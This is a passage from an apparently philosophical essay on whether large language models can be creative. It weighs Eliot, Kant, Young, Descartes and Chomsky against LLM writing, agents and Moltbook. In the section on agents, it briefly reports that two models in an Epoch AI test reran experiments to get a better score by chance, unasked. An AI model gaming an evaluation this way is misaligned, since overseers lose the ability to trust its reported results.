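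The Star's *Those who say AI will never match human creativity are wrong* (2025), an opinion piece by David Galef, who directs a creative writing programme in New Jersey, draws on another of Eliot's essays, in which Eliot says that a poet's mind is always combining experiences that other people keep apart, such as falling in love, reading Spinoza, the noise of a typewriter and the smell of cooking. Galef thinks that an LLM can do something similar. But three of the four are not texts, and an LLM has only read about them, so the comparison works only if descriptions of experiences can replace the experiences themselves.

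Galef also tells a story about a poet who insisted that AI would never write like Emily Dickinson. A colleague had ChatGPT write a quatrain in Dickinson's style, and the poet called it uninspired and banal. The colleague then presented a little-known quatrain by Dickinson herself, and the poet called that banal too. The poet may have been judging the supposed source, but Dickinson wrote about 1,800 poems, and some of them may well be banal.

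People who use Eliot to defend LLMs tend to leave out what he demanded of poets. He said a poet cannot take the past as a lump, "an indiscriminate bolus", and cannot be formed wholly by one or two favourite authors, which is only "an important experience of youth". Pretraining on trillions of words looks a lot like the first, and fine-tuning on one novelist's books looks like the second.

Eliot wanted poets to have a historical sense, an awareness of how European literature since Homer fits together and of their own place in it. An LLM can write a competent essay about who influenced whom, but we would have to look at its poems to find out whether it uses that knowledge when it writes them. Eliot added that much of the work of writing poetry must be "conscious and deliberate". He called poetry an escape from personality, but said that only people who have a personality know what it means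 to want to escape from one. An LLM may have no personality to escape from.

### Descartes's test for a mind

In 1637 René Descartes asked how we could tell a human being from a machine built to look and move like one. He granted that a machine might utter words and even cry out when touched. But he thought it could never arrange words in varied ways to give a fitting reply to whatever people said to it, as even the least intelligent people can. He therefore took such speech as the sign of a mind, which he believed no mechanism could explain.

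LLMs produce fitting speech, which Descartes thought no machine could do. One could conclude that they have minds, or that fitting speech does not require a mind and so was never a good test for one. Carchidi, in *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025), argues instead that LLMs fail Descartes's test once we state it carefully.

His version comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who revived Descartes's observation in the twentieth century as the "creative aspect" of language use. Human speech is unbounded, meaning there is no fixed stock of things to say. It is free from stimulus control, meaning a situation may prompt a remark but doesn't determine it. It is also appropriate, meaning other people recognise that the remark fits the situation. Carchidi's *Creative Minds Like Ours* (2024) had already applied this description to LLMs.

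"Creative" has an unusual meaning here. An ordinary remark over dinner has all three features, so it is just as creative as a great sonnet. An LLM could therefore write better poems than anyone alive and still not be creative in this sense.

The claim that LLMs are not fully unbounded is the weakest part of the case. Carchidi writes that LLMs are confined to a fixed list of words, phrases or sentences. Only the list of tokens is fixed, and a model can combine tokens to spell a word it has never seen, much as we can with 26 letters. He also argues that models don't connect words with meanings, because they make errors and sometimes fail to follow instructions. Such errors have become rarer as models have improved, and people make them too.

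### Does the prompt determine the output?

His stronger claim is that an LLM's output is tied to its prompt. The anonymous paper *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* (2026) defends this claim most fully. It distinguishes productivity from creativity. Productivity, which LLMs have a great deal of, is the ability to build endless new structures from a limited set of elements. Creativity is the use of that ability in ways that suit the situation but do not depend on any identifiable stimulus.

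The argument's first premise is that an LLM produces nothing until it receives an input, and then always produces an output. We can therefore identify the stimulus in advance, whatever the prompt is about, which we can't do with people. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that stimuli in a speaker's surroundings control what the speaker says. Chomsky objected in 1959 that we find out what the stimulus was only when we hear the remark. For example, someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", or that it is hanging too low, or ask whether you remember last summer's camping trip.

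The author argues that an LLM's replies are so often fitting because people made them so. GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. In the author's view, this improvement shows people adjusting a tool to their needs. A tool either works or malfunctions, and calling its output appropriate means only that the tool is working.

The author applies this even to a celebrated result from 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The author accepts that the disproof is new and correct, but says the model probably needed several runs and that the input determined what it wrote in each one.

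That example works against the argument. If the same prompt led to failure on some runs and to a disproof on another, the prompt did not determine what the model wrote. Random draws help explain why the runs differed, and a random draw is not a free choice. But Chomsky's point against Skinner was that we cannot predict what a speaker will say from the stimulus, and the same is true of the prompt and the model's output.

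The author compares our ability to predict that an LLM will answer with our inability to predict what a person will answer. If we compare like with like, much of the difference disappears, because most people reply when someone asks them a direct question, and nobody can predict the lines of an LLM's next sonnet.

Unlike language models, people also speak when nobody has asked them anything, though this is partly because a person always has some input, such as hunger, noise or a memory. If doctors kept a novelist unconscious and woke her only to answer questions, every answer would have an obvious trigger, but it would be as much hers as before.

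### Agents that work for hours

The claim is harder to defend for agents, which can work for hours after a single instruction because their own steps supply the later inputs. The author replies that an agent is still carrying out that instruction. A published catalogue describes eighteen ways to design agents, and in all of them the agent serves human goals.

The author also considers Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents had written more than 120,000 posts, some about forming a union or about a new religion called Crustafarianism. But people had to register their agents and direct them to post on particular subjects, and a timer called a heartbeat prompted the agents to take part again. The author concludes that these posts were tied to inputs as well. Moltbook is poor evidence for either side, because it is hard to tell how much of a strange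 post came from the agent rather than its owner.

The mathematical results are a better test, since OpenAI says it got most of them from a single prompt to an agent that then worked on its own. If the prompt has 100 words and the agent has since written 100,000 words of notes, the prompt is about a thousandth of the text from which the model computes its next word. It matters more than its length suggests, because it contains the goal. But what the agent tries next also depends on what it has already tried, and a request to prove the Unique Games Conjecture would not by itself have included the idea of inventing a new code.

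The prompt supplies an agent's goal but not most of the content. A mathematician working on a problem that a colleague gave her is in much the same position, except that she could drop the problem.

Agents sometimes depart from their instructions. The two models in Epoch AI's test, for example, reran experiments to get a better score by chance, which nobody had asked them to do. If a research assistant did this, we would say the assistant was inclined to cheat. On the paper's view, a model that doesn't serve the ends people gave it is only malfunctioning. Every output either serves those ends or doesn't, so it is hard to see what an agent could do that would count as showing an inclination.

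The author says a creative agent's behaviour would have to be independent of identifiable stimuli, and people would have to find it appropriate without regarding the agent as an extension of themselves. The second requirement depends on how people regard the agent, so the agent could not meet it through its behaviour alone.

The author also concedes that scientists may one day explain ordinary human speech. If they traced a witty remark to its causes in the speaker's brain and surroundings, the remark might no longer be creative by the paper's definition. Most people would probably conclude instead that creativity had never depended on our ignorance of its causes.

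### Intellect as what a system can do

On the functional view, intellect is a set of abilities, and anything has intellect to the extent that it has those abilities, whatever it is made of. Turing's imitation game is the classic expression of this view. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the interrogator takes it for the person. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* objects that the game assumes the machine will agree to play.

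Something like the functional view underlies both Pearson and colleagues' account of creativity as an ability and what Franceschelli and Musolesi call functionalist creativity.

Ted Chiang's kiosk is a problem for the functional view. As long as the hidden librarian can find a suitable book, the customer gets a good novel from a system that cannot write one. Defenders of the view can reply that we should ask for books that no library contains. That is a good reply, but then one excellent passage proves very little, because the ability to write becomes evident only across many varied requests.

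### One passage and six assumptions

A fine-tuned model and a writing student each imitated Marilynne Robinson from the same summary. Suppose the experts preferred the model's version, as they did in most such pairs.

The table shows what follows from each assumption. The last column applies the assumption to three human writers: an imitator such as the student, a ghostwriter who writes a politician's memoirs in the politician's voice, and a poet who writes an ode because a patron paid for it.

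| Assumption | Verdict on the passage | Premise that does the work | Could evidence change the verdict? | Human writers it would disqualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals grow from the writer's own nature (Young) | Not original | The passage comes from another writer's books | Yes, if a model wrote well in a manner it had not taken from any book | The imitator, and the ghostwriter when copying a voice |
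| Genius gives art its rule (Kant) | Not a work of genius | Genius is the opposite of imitation, and art needs a free maker | Partly: later writers might take a model's work as an example, but this would not show that the model was free | The imitator, and anyone who writes only for the pay |
| Poets fuse existing materials (Eliot) | A skilled but immature exercise | What counts is the new combination and its relation to earlier literature | Yes, by comparing the passage with that literature | The imitator, if one author is the only influence |
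| Creative speech is free of any stimulus (*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*) | Productive but not creative | The prompt set the model going | Hardly, because the paper treats unwanted behaviour as malfunction | None, or all three if a request counts as a stimulus |
| Creating requires conscious goals (the intentional agency condition) | Not creative | The model has no goals of its own | Only evidence that LLMs are conscious or are agents | None |
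| Creativity is an ability (Pearson and colleagues) | Creative within Robinson's style | The model can produce new and valuable passages repeatedly | Yes, if its other passages turned out to be formulaic | None, provided they could do it again |

An intentionalist about meaning might not get as far as the table, because without an author there would be no passage to judge.

The experts' preference matters to only some of these verdicts. It directly supports the ability account, and anyone who follows Eliot in judging the poetry and not the poet should take it seriously. Kant could accept it without changing his mind, because he distinguished taste, which judges works, from genius, which produces them, and held that a work can satisfy taste without being fine art. His position is consistent, but critics who would not change their minds if an LLM wrote a good poem can't use its bad poems as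 evidence against its creativity.

It is hard to reject only the machine's excerpt, because the student's version also comes from Robinson's books, and on Young's premise both are copies. If a request from the researchers is enough to make the model's writing unfree, it should make the student's unfree too. The difference must then be that the student could have refused, or meant something by the words. Those claims about freedom and intention would be just as true if the student had written the better passage.

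Young and Kant both defend genius, but they differ over work done for pay. Young says that Virgil and Horace owed their talents to heaven but their works to their patrons, and that a large reward can reveal a talent nobody had suspected. Kant distinguishes art, which is agreeable in itself, from handicraft, which attracts people only because of what it brings them, such as pay. Kant's test would exclude a good deal of English literature. Samuel Johnson said that "no man but a blockhead ever wrote, except for money", and few critics would now call his essays handicraft for that reason.

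When a ghostwriter writes a politician's book, most people think that the politician didn't write it and that the ghostwriter may have written it creatively. They treat authorship and creativity as separate questions here, but often confuse them when a machine is involved. They could also ask separately whether a prompter wrote a text and whether the LLM wrote it creatively.

People also switch assumptions without noticing. A critic who hears Milton in a living poet's lines may praise the poet's sense of tradition, then hear Milton in an LLM's lines and call them second-hand. This critic judges the poet by Eliot's standard and the LLM by Young's. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they use Eliot's description of the poet's mind as a receptacle to argue that LLMs are creative, but forget the historical sense he also required of poets. Young was more consistent, since he applied his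 standard to a human poet, Pope.
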